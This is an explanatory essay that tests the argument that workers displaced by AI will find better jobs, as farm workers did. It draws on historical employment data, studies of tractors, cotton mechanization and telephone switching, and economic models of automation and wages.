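# Does labor's historical move out of agriculture show that workers displaced by AI will find better jobs?

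## The argument from farming and the employment record behind it

The argument from farming, which many economists make, is that workers displaced by artificial intelligence (AI) will find new and better jobs, as displaced farm workers did. Farming employed about 41% of American workers in 1900 and about 2% in 2000. Machines had taken over most of the labor, but mass unemployment did not follow, because factories, offices, shops and hospitals hired far more people than the farms let go. Critics reply that a tractor can only do farm work, while artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to perform every task that people can, could do the new work as well.

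The argument combines three claims that need separate tests:

- Total employment held up as farm work disappeared.
- The displaced workers themselves ended up better off.
- AI will follow the same course.

National employment figures can settle only the claim about total employment. Total employment can hold up even when the people who left farming do badly, if their children or new immigrants take the good jobs. Finding out how the displaced workers fared therefore requires records of individual workers. Forecasting AI's effect on jobs also requires an explanation of why total employment held up as workers left farming.

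### How far farm employment fell

Sources agree closely on farming's share of the US workforce in the twentieth century. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005), written for the US Department of Agriculture, puts it at 41% in 1900, 16% in 1945 and 1.9% in 2000. The denominator changes from the whole labor force to employed people only, but this matters little for a fall this large. *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960* (Lebergott, 1966) gives 40.2% for 1900, based on everyone in the labor force aged ten and over.

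Estimates for earlier years differ. For 1850, Lebergott puts farming at 54.8% of the labor force, Weiss's *U.S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860* (1992) at 59.7%, and the National Research Council's *Colleges of Agriculture at the Land Grant Universities* (1995) at 64%. Weiss counted fewer enslaved people as farm workers than Lebergott had, but added about 630,000 workers to the farm total whom the 1850 census listed only as laborers. For 1880, Lebergott's figure is 51.3%, while *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) gives "more than 40 percent," based on census occupations and excluding workers under 18 or over 64.

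Farming's share of US workers, in percent:

| Year | Lebergott | Weiss | National Research Council | Dimitri and colleagues | Deming and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Labor force, 10 and over | Labor force, 10 and over | Labor force | Workforce; later, employed only | Workers 18–64, by occupation |
| 1800 | 73.7 (later revised to 83.3) | 74.4 | – | – | – |
| 1850 | 54.8 | 59.7 | 64 | – | – |
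| 1880 | 51.3 | – | 49 | – | over 40 |
| 1900 | 40.2 | – | – | 41 | about 40 |
| 1930 | 21.6 | – | – | 21.5 | – |
| 1960 | 8.1 | – | – | – | – |
| 1970 | – | – | – | 4 | about 3 |
| 2000 | – | – | – | 1.9 | – |

The number of farm workers kept growing until 1910, when it reached 11.8 million by Lebergott's count, even though their share of the labor force was falling because the rest of the economy grew faster. Over the next fifty years the number fell by about half, to 6.0 million, while the nonfarm labor force grew by about 42 million. The labor force includes people who are looking for work, so its growth does not prove that they found jobs. But the MIT economist David Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, points out that the employed share of the population rose over the twentieth century, even as women moved into paid work, and that unemployment shows no long-run increase.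 The claim about total employment is therefore well supported for the United States.

### Why work did not run out

The usual explanation starts with the price of food. When mechanical reapers and threshers first cut the cost of grain in the nineteenth century, many people spent as much as half their income on basic foods, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Farms and Farm Structure*. As an illustration, suppose a household earns $100 a week and spends $50 of it on food. Machinery then doubles what each farm worker produces, and the price of food halves. Appetites are limited, so the household eats only a tenth more. Its food bill drops to $27.50, and farms need 45% fewer workers. The household spends the $22.50 it saves on clothes, housing, doctors or entertainment, and the firms that sell those things need people to produce them.

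Some of the new spending follows the new technology, as when cars put stable hands out of work and motels and fast-food restaurants grew up to serve drivers. Other spending has nothing to do with it. Autor gives the examples of restaurant meals, cleaning and haircare, where machines neither replace workers nor help them much, so that richer customers mean more jobs. This step has a condition attached: buyers must not shift so heavily toward the goods that machines have made cheap that labor-intensive services lose out. (Technically, the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of sector must not exceed one.)

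Economists call the opposite belief the "theory of the Lump of Labour", the idea that the amount of work is fixed, so whatever one worker does is lost to the others. The British economist David Schloss attacked it in 1891. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) consider this dismissal less solid than it looks. Schloss offered no explicit justification, and the modern one is that productivity raises purchasing power and consumers' wants are unlimited, so the demand for labor must be unlimited too. But labor demand keeps pace with productivity only if the labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers) stays constant, and the US labor share has fallen by about 6 percentage points since the early 2000s. Someone can also reject the idea that the amount of work is fixed and still think that machines may become the cheaper way to do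 that work.

In a 2016 talk, *Will automation take away all our jobs?*, Autor named the two halves of his explanation. The "never-get-enough principle" is that people want more as they get richer. An average worker in 2015 could have had the average living standard of 1915 by working 17 weeks a year, but most people do not choose to. The "O-ring principle" is that when machines make most steps of a job reliable, the steps that people still perform become more valuable. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Bank tellers are the main example. Cash machines helped cut the number of tellers per branch by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. US teller employment rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, and tellers counted less cash and sold more services.

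In the talk, Autor also imagines himself as an Iowa farmer in 1900. An economist tells him that farm jobs will fall from 40% of all jobs to 2% and asks what everyone else will do. The farmer could not have predicted app development, radiology or yoga instruction. Autor therefore thinks it is arrogant to predict the end of work just because we can't name the next jobs. This is a fair point against confident pessimism, but it gives no reason to expect that the jobs will come. The never-get-enough principle doesn't give one either, because even if unlimited wants create unlimited demand for goods and services, people get the resulting work only where they can still do it better or more cheaply than the alternatives. In his 2015 article, Autor acknowledges that no economic law guarantees every adult a living. He also credits much of the successful move out of farming to the spread of free high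 schools, which the farm states led, and describes such adjustments as "neither rapid, automatic, nor cheap."

### Displacement and reinstatement

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model machines taking over old tasks and people gaining new ones as separate events. They treat production as a range of tasks running from N − 1 to N. Capital, meaning machines and software, performs the tasks up to a threshold I, and people perform the rest. Displacement is a rise in I, as machines take over tasks that people used to do. Reinstatement is a rise in N, as new tasks appear in which people have a comparative advantage (they give up less other output by doing them than machines would). In the simplest version, the labor share equals N − I. If I rises by 0.05, the labor share falls by five percentage points, and N must rise by the same amount to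 restore it.

Automation also lowers costs and raises output, which increases demand for the tasks that people still do. Total wages equal output times labor's share of it, so automation raises total wages only if output grows proportionally more than that share shrinks. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about highly productive machines than about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which replace workers but raise productivity only slightly.

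Farm mechanization fits the model well. Between about 1850 and 1870, the labor share in US agriculture fell from 33% to 17%. Meanwhile, economic activity moved to industry, which relied much more on labor. The labor share within industry also rose, from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo take that rise as a sign of new tasks in factories and, later, in clerical work.

They inferred both effects from industry accounts for the decades after World War II. If an industry's labor share fell by more than wages and capital costs could explain, they counted the excess as displacement, and if it rose by more than these could explain, they counted the excess as reinstatement.

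| Effect on US labor demand, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Growth of total wages per person | 2.5% | 1.33% |

In the earlier period, displacement and reinstatement almost cancelled out, as one would expect if the argument from farming were right. After 1987, displacement sped up but reinstatement slowed, whereas both should have sped up if displacement created new tasks by itself. The net loss reduced labor demand by 10% over the thirty years. Acemoglu and Restrepo find no recent equivalent of the reinstatement that accompanied farm mechanization. A World Economic Forum article (2020) on their follow-up paper adds that the newer tasks mostly benefit high-skill workers. One weakness of the estimates is that they measure reinstatement as a residual, so anything else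 that raised an industry's labor share would also count as new tasks.

### Who gets new work

Autor and co-authors have tried to observe the new tasks more directly by tracking new work, meaning job titles absent from earlier census lists. As *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports, they estimated in 2024 that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018, and 74% of professional employment, was in titles absent in 1940. Both figures are probably too high. Earlier studies assumed that the share of an occupation's workers in new jobs equaled the share of its titles that were new, so if 10 of 200 titles were new, they counted 5% of the workers as holding new jobs. For the 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues instead matched workers' descriptions of their jobs to the title lists. They found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 held titles added since 1970, compared with about a third under the older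 method.

Comparisons between decades are even less reliable. In the 2024 data, the share of labor in job titles added during the preceding decade rose from 3.8% in 1990 to 11.4% in 2000, but in an earlier count by Jeffrey Lin, new work fell from 8.2% to 4.4% between the same years. The Census Bureau barely updated its list of titles in 1990 and 2010, apparently for administrative reasons, so the lists alone are poor evidence of whether new work is appearing faster or more slowly.

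The employment record is better evidence on who gets new work. From 2011 to 2023, workers under 30 were the most likely to hold new work and those aged 55 to 64 the least. Workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold it than high school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county. In 1950, more than four in ten people in new work had production or clerical jobs, around the middle of the pay scale. Today, more than four in ten are professionals or managers. A factory worker displaced in 1950 was much closer to the typical new job than a displaced clerk is now.

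New work pays about 1.8% more than work with older job titles, after adjustment for occupation, industry, county and personal characteristics. The premium is about 4.7% for titles from 2000–2018, 1.6% for those from 1980–2000, and slightly below zero for those from the 1970s. For titles linked to technology, it is about 9% in the newest group and also disappears in the oldest. Autor and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the knowledge new work requires becomes less scarce as more people acquire it, though they cannot fully rule out that the newest jobs are just better jobs. If their interpretation is right, a steady supply of well-paid new work depends on people continually inventing new specialties.

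One of their findings is more encouraging for people already in the workforce. In 1950, the share of new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties where the government had financed large manufacturing plants during World War II than in comparable counties. There was no such gap in 1940. People who had lived in those counties before the plants arrived were also more likely to move into new work. This gap is small compared with the national share of 7.2%, but the finding suggests that public investment can bring new work to existing residents.

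### From the number of jobs to the value of expertise

Autor's 2015 case rested on the view that programmers could automate only what they could spell out as rules. People know how to do many things, such as recognize a face or make a persuasive argument, without being able to state the rules they follow. This is called Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Autor saw that machine learning might get around it but called the remaining obstacles immense, and he expected people to keep the tasks that need flexibility, judgment and common sense. In a later essay in *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson write that modern AI has arguably overcome the paradox because it learns from examples. That removes much of Autor's 2015 reason for expecting the valuable leftover tasks to stay with people.

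The essay also shifts the question from how many jobs there will be to what human expertise will be worth. Since 1980 computers have taken over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so wages rose 39% while employment fell 32%. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, such as tracking stock and computing prices. Almost anyone could do the rest, so employment grew 175% while wages fell 13%. Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, Autor and Thompson found that a one standard deviation rise in the expertise an occupation required went with an 18% rise in wages, and that employment tended to move the other way. Judged only by the number of jobs, the inventory clerks would therefore count as a success despite their lower wages, which is a problem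 for an argument that promises *better* work.

Autor and Thompson still reject the belief that only so much new expertise remains for people to master, which they call the "lump of expertise fallacy". But they accept that the people who benefit from new expertise are usually not those whose expertise has lost its value, and that new expertise may not arrive fast enough to offset the losses. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs much like today's, and less sure about 2040 and 2050.

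For the longer run they describe two scenarios. In one, people are failing to imagine the jobs of the future, as the farmers of 1900 did, and new kinds of work grow up around AI, in which people direct it, interpret its output, and decide which problems it should solve. But they caution that such partnerships can be short-lived. In chess and Go, teams of humans and machines briefly beat either alone, until the machines improved enough to make the human partner useless.

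In the other scenario, AI does every task better, faster and more cheaply than people, and human expertise loses its economic value. Beachfront land and social status would still be scarce, but labor would not. Most people would have nothing to sell, in economies that now pay workers roughly 60% of value added. Autor's 2015 article ended with Herbert Simon's remark from the 1960s that the world's problems were ones of scarcity, not "intolerable abundance", and judged that the evidence favored Simon. Autor and Thompson now use the same phrase for an outcome they take seriously. They fear that a democracy might not last if most citizens live on claims rather than earnings. They also fear that the crisis could come well before AI can do all human work, if labor's share of income falls steeply in the next decade or two.

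## What happened to the workers whose farm and craft work was mechanized

Whether people who left farming ended up better off depends largely on why they left. Economists call it "pull" when better technology in industry attracts workers from farms, and "push" when better technology on farms, together with people's limited appetite for food, leaves farms needing fewer workers. Workers who are pulled have usually found something better, but those pushed out by machines must take what is available. AI would push workers out, so the closest precedents are the times and places where machines pushed people off farms.

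### Pushed out or drawn out

*Structural Change Out of Agriculture* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke, 2011) compares pull and push in 12 industrialized countries since the nineteenth century. It finds that pull dominated until 1920 and push after 1960, and that pull mattered more in countries at an early stage of the move out of farming.

A rough estimate for the United States in French's *Essays in Labor Economics* (2022) supports the same conclusion. New machinery explains at most 9% of workers' moves out of farming between 1910 and 1920, when farmers were buying their first tractors and larger implements. Most of the people who left would have left anyway, and on average they moved to better-paid occupations. Their success is weak evidence about how displaced workers fare, because machinery displaced few of them.

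### Generations and the speed of change

Farm employment also fell because many young people never took up farm work. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, attribute nearly half of the global decline in farm employment during the twentieth century to new cohorts entering the labor market. They interpret this mainly as an effect of education, which fits the credit Autor gives to the farm states' high schools. In their model, rising human capital (people's skills and schooling) accounts for 40% of the decline if prices stay fixed, and about 20% once prices and wages adjust.

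How much of the move out of farming can come from young people choosing other work depends on how fast farming shrinks. Farming's share of the US workforce fell from 41% in 1900 to 16% in 1945, or about 2.1% a year, and then to 4% by 1970, or about 5.4% a year. If careers last 45 years, there are equal numbers of workers at every age, and the total workforce stays constant, then one farm worker in 45, or about 2.2%, retires each year. Under these assumptions, the fall before 1945 could have happened without anyone changing jobs, as long as enough young people chose other work.

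Farm employment fell faster after 1945 than retirement alone can explain. Even if no young person had taken up farming after that year, about 7% of the workforce would still have been on farms in 1970. Roughly a fifth of the farm workers of 1945 had to leave farming before they reached retirement age.

The arithmetic shows only what was possible before 1945. Many people did change jobs. In French's data, 32% of farm workers left farming between 1910 and 1920, although wrongly matched records probably inflate that figure. But the slow pace of change gave people a choice that a faster change would remove. If AI halved employment in an occupation within five years, only about 11 of every 100 workers would retire in that time. Another 39 would have to change occupation or stop working, even if employers hired no newcomers. The adjustment would fall mainly on incumbent workers, the people already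 in an occupation when a new technology reaches it.

### Tractors and the people already on the farm

Economists can study incumbent workers of a century ago with linked census data, which match a person's records across censuses by name, birth year and birthplace. Eisner (2021), in *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, used such data to follow Midwestern men from 1910 to 1930 and from 1910 to 1940.

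Comparing places with many and few tractors would be misleading, because the most productive farms may have bought tractors first. Eisner instead used the crops each county grew in 1910, before mass-produced tractors existed, to help predict how many tractors it later had. Early tractors worked well on small grains and hay but sat too low to pass through rows of growing corn. The 1910 crops serve as an instrumental variable, which means the estimate relies only on the differences in tractor numbers that the crops predict. The estimate is fair only if those crops did not affect workers' later lives except through tractors. Eisner then compared farm workers with other men in the same county to cancel out anything that affected the whole county.

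Eisner's estimates are for one extra tractor per 100 acres of farmland. That is a very large change, since in 1930 the United States had about a million tractors on nearly a billion acres, or around 0.1 per 100 acres. The table scales the estimates down to a county with 0.2 tractors per 100 acres.

Effect of having 0.2 tractors per 100 acres instead of none, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Farm workers of 1910, by 1930 | Farm workers of 1910, by 1940 | Farm boys of 1910, by 1930 | Farm boys of 1910, by 1940 |
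|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | −3.1 | −0.8 | +1.6* | −0.1* |
| Out of the labor force | +3.8 | +0.9 | −0.5* | +0.1* |
| Working in farming | +0.2* | +1.3 | +7.7 | +6.6 |

\* Not distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

Workers already in farming were less likely to have a job twenty years later, mostly because they had stopped looking for one. The effect was much smaller by 1940. Eisner suggests that local differences may have evened out by then, or that the 1940 sample differs because it leaves out men who died during the 1930s.

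Boys who were under 18 and living on farms in 1910 did not lose employment, and they were more likely to farm as adults. Eisner explains that tractors changed the skills that farming required, and that the young could learn the new ones more easily. In the argument from farming, by contrast, the young move on to better work elsewhere. By 1940 these men had less schooling than they would have had without the tractors, and their wages were about $86 a year lower at the tractor density used in the table. They were also more likely to have income other than wages, as farmers usually do, so it is unclear whether they were worse off overall.

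Despite a sample of several hundred thousand men, these results have two weaknesses. Eisner repeated the comparison for 1900–1910, when there were few tractors, and already found sizable differences in employment. The different crops used to predict tractor use also produced conflicting estimates for several outcomes. Either tractors had different effects in different places, or the crops were related to employment for reasons unrelated to tractors. The fall in incumbents' employment is plausible, but some of it may have other causes.

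French studied the whole country over a shorter period, from 1910 to 1920, and used the smoothness of the land as an instrument for mechanization. Tractors and large implements worked badly on ground that rises and falls every few meters, so farmers on smooth land bought more machinery. Two checks support this approach. In 1900, before the new machines arrived, rough land was no less productive per worker than smooth land, but by 1920 it was less productive. The extra machinery that farmers bought because their land was smooth also had no detectable effect on whether people in the county who worked outside farming changed occupation.

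The effects differed between wage laborers and farmers. Where investment in machinery was one standard deviation higher, wage laborers were about 10 percentage points more likely to leave farming, compared with an average of 50%. For farmers and their families, the increase was about 2.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In those places, the value of a farm worker's output, after subtracting the cost of land and equipment, was also $222 a year higher in 1940, when the average was about $600. French counts this mainly as a gain for farm owners and their families.

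French found no effect on whether the displaced laborers were working in 1920, whereas Eisner did find one for 1930, when tractors were far more common. The laborers in French's study took local jobs and were no more likely to move to another county.

### Did the displaced laborers earn less?

The census did not record wages until 1940, so French gave each man the average 1940 pay for his occupation in his county. By this measure, laborers who left farming had occupations paying an average of $1,046 a year, compared with $777 for all the men who had been farm laborers in 1910, so leaving farming typically led to better-paid work. But men who left highly mechanized counties went into occupations that paid about 10% less than those of men who left less mechanized counties. Because this compares them only with other men who left farming, it does not show that they did worse than they would have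 done as farmhands.

Even that comparison has a selection problem. Suppose 50 of every 100 laborers leave farming in a county with little machinery, and 60 in a county with a lot. If the extra ten are less skilled or less healthy than the other fifty, average pay among those who left will be lower in the mechanized county even if machines reduced nobody's pay. The instrument does not solve this, because it makes the counties comparable but not the groups who left farming. For selection to explain the whole gap, the extra ten would have to earn only about half as much as the other fifty.

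French found no signs of selection. Leavers from the two kinds of county were equally likely to have been literate in 1910, and they went into occupations with similar levels of education. But literacy is a blunt measure of ability when more than 90% of the men in the sample could read. French thinks it more likely that displaced men crowded into local labor markets with few other jobs. The pay gap shrinks by nearly three quarters when each occupation is valued at its national average pay instead of its local pay. This suggests that displaced men entered much the same occupations as other leavers, but in places where those occupations paid less.

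The 10% estimate is also imprecise enough that chance could explain it. A smaller group of the same men, whose actual wages appear in the 1940 census, earned about a third less than comparable men who left farming, but that estimate also has a wide margin of error. The linked sample underrepresents some of the people most at risk. Black men were 16% of the eligible farm workers but only 9% of those French could follow. The evidence that machines pushed laborers out of farming is therefore stronger than the evidence that those laborers earned less afterward.

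French also followed the workers' sons to 1940. Sons of farmers in highly mechanized counties earned about 17% more than sons of farmers elsewhere. Sons of men who had left farming in those counties earned about 24% less than sons of men who had left farming elsewhere, though this comparison has the same selection problem. For the sons of wage laborers as a whole, French found no effect on pay.

The difference between farmers and farmhands may matter more for AI than any of the pay estimates. Farmers gained because they ran the businesses that used the new machines. French notes that workers today rarely own much of the equipment their employers use. An office worker whose employer buys an AI system is therefore in the same position as a farmhand.

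### Cotton pickers, handloom weavers and telephone operators

International Harvester began commercial production of mechanical cotton pickers in 1948, and millions of workers, many of them Black, left the cotton fields in the decades after World War II. A study by Peterson and Kislev attributed 79% of the decline in hand picking to factory wages drawing workers away and 21% to machines.

Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, reversed that conclusion using better data on the costs of hand and machine picking in 12 states between 1949 and 1964. The real rate for picking fell by 31%, whereas farmers would have had to raise it to keep pickers if factories had been luring them away. Grove and Heinicke estimate that cheaper machines explain about half or more of the decline in hand picking, and that higher wages outside farming explain at most 26%.

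Machines weren't the only reason farms needed fewer workers. A federal program called the Soil Bank paid farmers to plant grass instead of cotton, and in the four years it operated, the amount of cotton picked by hand fell more than one and a half times as fast as usual. The share attributed to machines also depends on the statistical model. It dropped to 10% when Grove and Heinicke left crop yields out of their equation for labor demand, as Peterson and Kislev had.

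Planters insisted at the time that machines had replaced only workers who had already left. But Mae Bertha Carter, who had worked in the fields, recalled, "That was the time we was told to leave the farm." Grove and Heinicke did not track individual workers, so they cannot say how many pickers found better work in the cities. They suspect that many who stayed behind did badly, because the old cotton belt still has some of the deepest rural poverty in the country.

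British handloom weavers suffered mainly through falling pay. The statistician George Henry Wood estimated that there were about 240,000 of them in the cotton trade in 1820 and about as many in 1830. Their average earnings, however, fell from about 20 shillings a week in 1806 to about 6 shillings in 1830, as power looms spread and too many people competed for the remaining handwork. A count of jobs in 1830 would not have shown this harm. The number of weavers fell only later, to about 43,000 by 1850.

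For American telephone operators, the losses were more clearly limited to one generation. Mechanical switching replaced much of their work between 1920 and 1940. In a linked-census study that Eisner summarizes, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) found that incumbent operators were likely to be out of work or in lower-paid work ten years after the change. Later cohorts did not have lower employment overall, because other jobs were growing. The later cohorts' experience is probably the best historical support for the optimistic view of AI, but it concerns only people who would otherwise have become operators.

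### Displacement in a depression

Jobs outside farming were not always growing. Boone and Wilse-Samson, in *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration* (2023), linked the records of 9.3 million men across the 1930 and 1940 censuses. From 1930 to 1933, the worst years of the Great Depression, the US farm population rose by 2 million as people moved from towns to farms and the usual migration to cities stopped.

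The newcomers mostly went to hilly areas with little machinery, where families could grow their own food. Farm areas with smoother land, which suited machines, lost people. Residents of these smoother areas were more likely to leave their county than residents of hilly areas, but no more likely to move to a nonfarm home, which means many were moving to other farms, often poorer ones. Home-grown vegetables increased more in hilly counties but hired farm labor did not, which suggests that people went there to live off their own food rather than to take jobs. As in French's study, ownership offered protection, and men who owned their farm homes were much less likely to leave than tenants were.

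Boone and Wilse-Samson found no similar movement toward hilly areas in any other decade between 1860 and 1940. Their measure also captures other features of land suited to machinery, including larger farms and more dependence on crop markets, so they cannot isolate the effect of tractors. Still, their results show that moving from farm work to a better job usually depended on other employers hiring at the time. If AI displaced many people during a recession, or weakened hiring across many industries, displaced workers could likewise end up in less productive work than they had before.

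### The gains, and who paid for them

Alongside these losses, mechanization brought large gains in output. Steckel and White (2012), cited by Eisner, estimate that farm mechanization had made the US economy about 8% larger by 1954 than it would have been with the farm technology of 1910. Grove and Heinicke argue that mechanization also helped Black Americans in the long run, because once southern landowners no longer needed cheap field labor, they had less reason to defend the system of racial control that supplied it.

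French used a model of the labor market to weigh gains against losses, simulating the lives of 30,000 workers with and without the new farm technology. About 84% were better off with the technology and 16% were worse off. Among adults, the losses came to 18% of the gains. Including children alive at the time lowers the figure to 11%, because many of them could choose an occupation after the worst of the upheaval. Even so, children bore about a fifth of the losses.

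The model fits some of the historical data poorly. In the model, farmers earn 85% as much as high-skilled workers, but the figure in French's data is 46%. The model also has almost no pay gap between younger and older farm laborers, although the real gap was large. Its split between winners and losers is therefore only a rough guide.

If the estimate is even roughly right, the winners could have compensated the losers in full and kept most of their gains. But displaced cotton workers received no such compensation. Congress doubled agricultural research funds in 1946, and public researchers helped develop a system of machines and chemicals that eliminated most field work in cotton. Petitions for retraining or relocation aid failed.

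## Economic theory on whether general AI leaves people well-paid work

### Workers and horses

Horses also lost their farm work to tractors, and they found no other work. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, six times as many as in 1840 (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*). The number on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960 (Olmstead and Rhode 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people's role in production would shrink in the same way.

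The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how demand for horses held up through earlier changes in transport, before engines replaced them. A horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport meant that people shipped far more. Railways then wiped out most coach services on competing routes. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But goods and passengers still had to reach the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In 1900, someone could have cited this record to predict that there would still be work for horses, just as people cite the move out of farming to predict that there will be work for people displaced by AI. The prediction would have been wrong because the engine, once engineers had improved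 it, could do nearly all the work that people used horses for.

The threat to horses did not show up in productivity figures either. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, pointed out that the harvest per remaining horse rose as tractors spread, even though horses were becoming less cost-effective than tractors.

Leontief's forecast for human workers has not come true so far. In 1982, when US unemployment was above 10%, he feared it would keep rising from one business cycle to the next. Instead, it fell to 5.5% or lower in several later periods, as Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes. This counts against his timing, but it does not show what would happen if machines could do all human work.

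Brynjolfsson and McAfee give several reasons why people might not lose their work to machines as horses did. People have much wider abilities than horses, including dexterity and common sense, and they want some services from other people. They can also own property, vote and revolt. Property and votes could protect people's incomes, but they do not create jobs. The argument about wider abilities does concern jobs, but in 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee were confident in it only for about the next decade. How long it holds depends on whether some human tasks will always be too hard for machines.

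### A race between automation and capital

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) builds a model around that uncertainty. It divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, measured by the computing power (compute) a machine needs to do them. Machines and people are interchangeable in every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. This frontier rises over time. Production needs all the tasks, so a shortage of one limits what the others can produce.

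Wages depend on how scarce people are compared with machines. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, labor stays scarce as long as

capital / labor > Φ / (1 − Φ).

While this holds, each task reserved for people gets less labor than each automated task gets capital, and people earn more than machines. Once it fails, there are too many people for the tasks that only they can do, so some have to compete with machines directly, and all wages fall to what an equivalent machine earns.

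Automation can therefore raise wages for a long time and then cut them quickly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labor. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall about 85% by the time machines can do 91%. Only people can do the remaining 9%, but that is too few tasks to keep labor scarce.

Building more machines works in the opposite direction, because it makes the remaining human tasks scarcer relative to everything else. This is the race between automation and capital accumulation. If human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, there will always be some that only people can do, and wages can rise forever as long as automation is not too fast. Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameter values imply the following:

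| Remaining human-only tasks automated per year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after wages fall to the machine level |

The values are illustrative, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages. Faster automation helps workers up to a point, beyond which it slows wage growth and eventually ends it.

If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, perhaps because the human brain has finite capacity, machines will eventually be able to do even the hardest task. More capital then no longer helps workers, because every new machine can replace a worker in any task. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse. Korinek and Suh's parameters imply a final wage about 64% below the starting wage, although output keeps growing at 18% a year.

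Other assumptions can change these results. In one variant, Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income. Wages then peak after about ten years even in their slow scenario, because the shortage holds back investment in machines. In another, AI also speeds up research, and technology can improve so fast that wages recover even though machines can do everything.

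Korinek and Suh's model also gives a reason to doubt that new kinds of work will preserve employment, because it treats a new job as a new combination of old tasks. Writing instructions for AI systems, for example, consists of defining a goal, drafting text, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. If machines can already do each of those steps, they can do the new job as soon as it appears. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 model, by contrast, reinstatement (the creation of new tasks) helps workers because people start with an advantage in those tasks.

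### Korinek and Autor on the scarcity of labor

Korinek and Autor debated this question in a New York Times discussion in February 2026, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarizes. Korinek said that wages rose so far above preindustrial levels because labor had been the economy's scarcest input for centuries. Before that, according to *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of one of Korinek's talks, land was the scarce input and people were disposable. If AGI makes labor easy to reproduce, people could lose the economic position they gained in the Industrial Revolution. New jobs would still appear, Korinek adds in the excerpts in *What if labor becomes unnecessary* (2026), but machines would learn them faster than people and do them more cheaply.

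Autor replied that work need not end if the AI companies succeed. He said that Silicon Valley has never employed many people, yet employment elsewhere grew strongly during its rise, and that cars, aircraft and telecommunications all created new industries. Korinek conceded that the companies' bets on AGI might fail, but said the historical link between technology and rising wages might also end.

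Korinek and Autor disagree partly about whether AGI will arrive. Korinek accepts that more modest AI could cause disruption followed by adaptation, as in the past, and Autor has described a future in which human expertise loses its value. But the new industries Autor cites hired people because no machine could do the work, so they cannot show what would happen under AGI.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

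Some economists argue that people could keep good jobs even if AI became better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith made this argument from comparative advantage in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) and restated it on the blog Noahpinion in 2026. In his example, a unit of compute produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. If compute is limited, using it for the appointment means giving up the $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense for the human to see the patient.

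The example works only while there is too little compute to do both jobs. It also shows who should do the work, but not whether the work pays enough to live on. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* compares a horse that can plow one acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day with a tractor that can plow five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in plowing because it gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it plows, while the tractor gives up 10. Letting the horse plow one acre therefore frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if that hauling earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer will get rid of the horse. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the same point about people, who could keep a comparative advantage in a few tasks but earn only a fraction of their present wages.

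The cost of the compute needed to do a person's work sets a ceiling on their wage. Suppose that replacing an hour of someone's work takes 100 units of compute at $0.30 each. No employer will pay that person more than $30 an hour. If better software cuts the requirement to one unit, the person may still be employable, but for no more than $0.30 an hour.

Scarce compute would raise the ceiling on wages. If other users of AI bid the price of a unit up to $30, replacing that hour of work would again cost $30, and an employer could afford to pay a person that much. Smith argues that this will keep happening because a richer society will find ever more valuable uses for AI. But high prices encourage companies to build more chips and data centers. Korinek and Suh find that returns on compute can be very high at first but fall to the level of other capital as supply catches up. The total value of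 AI can keep growing even as each extra unit of compute becomes worth less.

Smith writes in his 2026 introduction that comparative advantage protects good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people. He thinks the rising cost of chip factories might do this, and also favors legal limits on the land and energy that data centers use.

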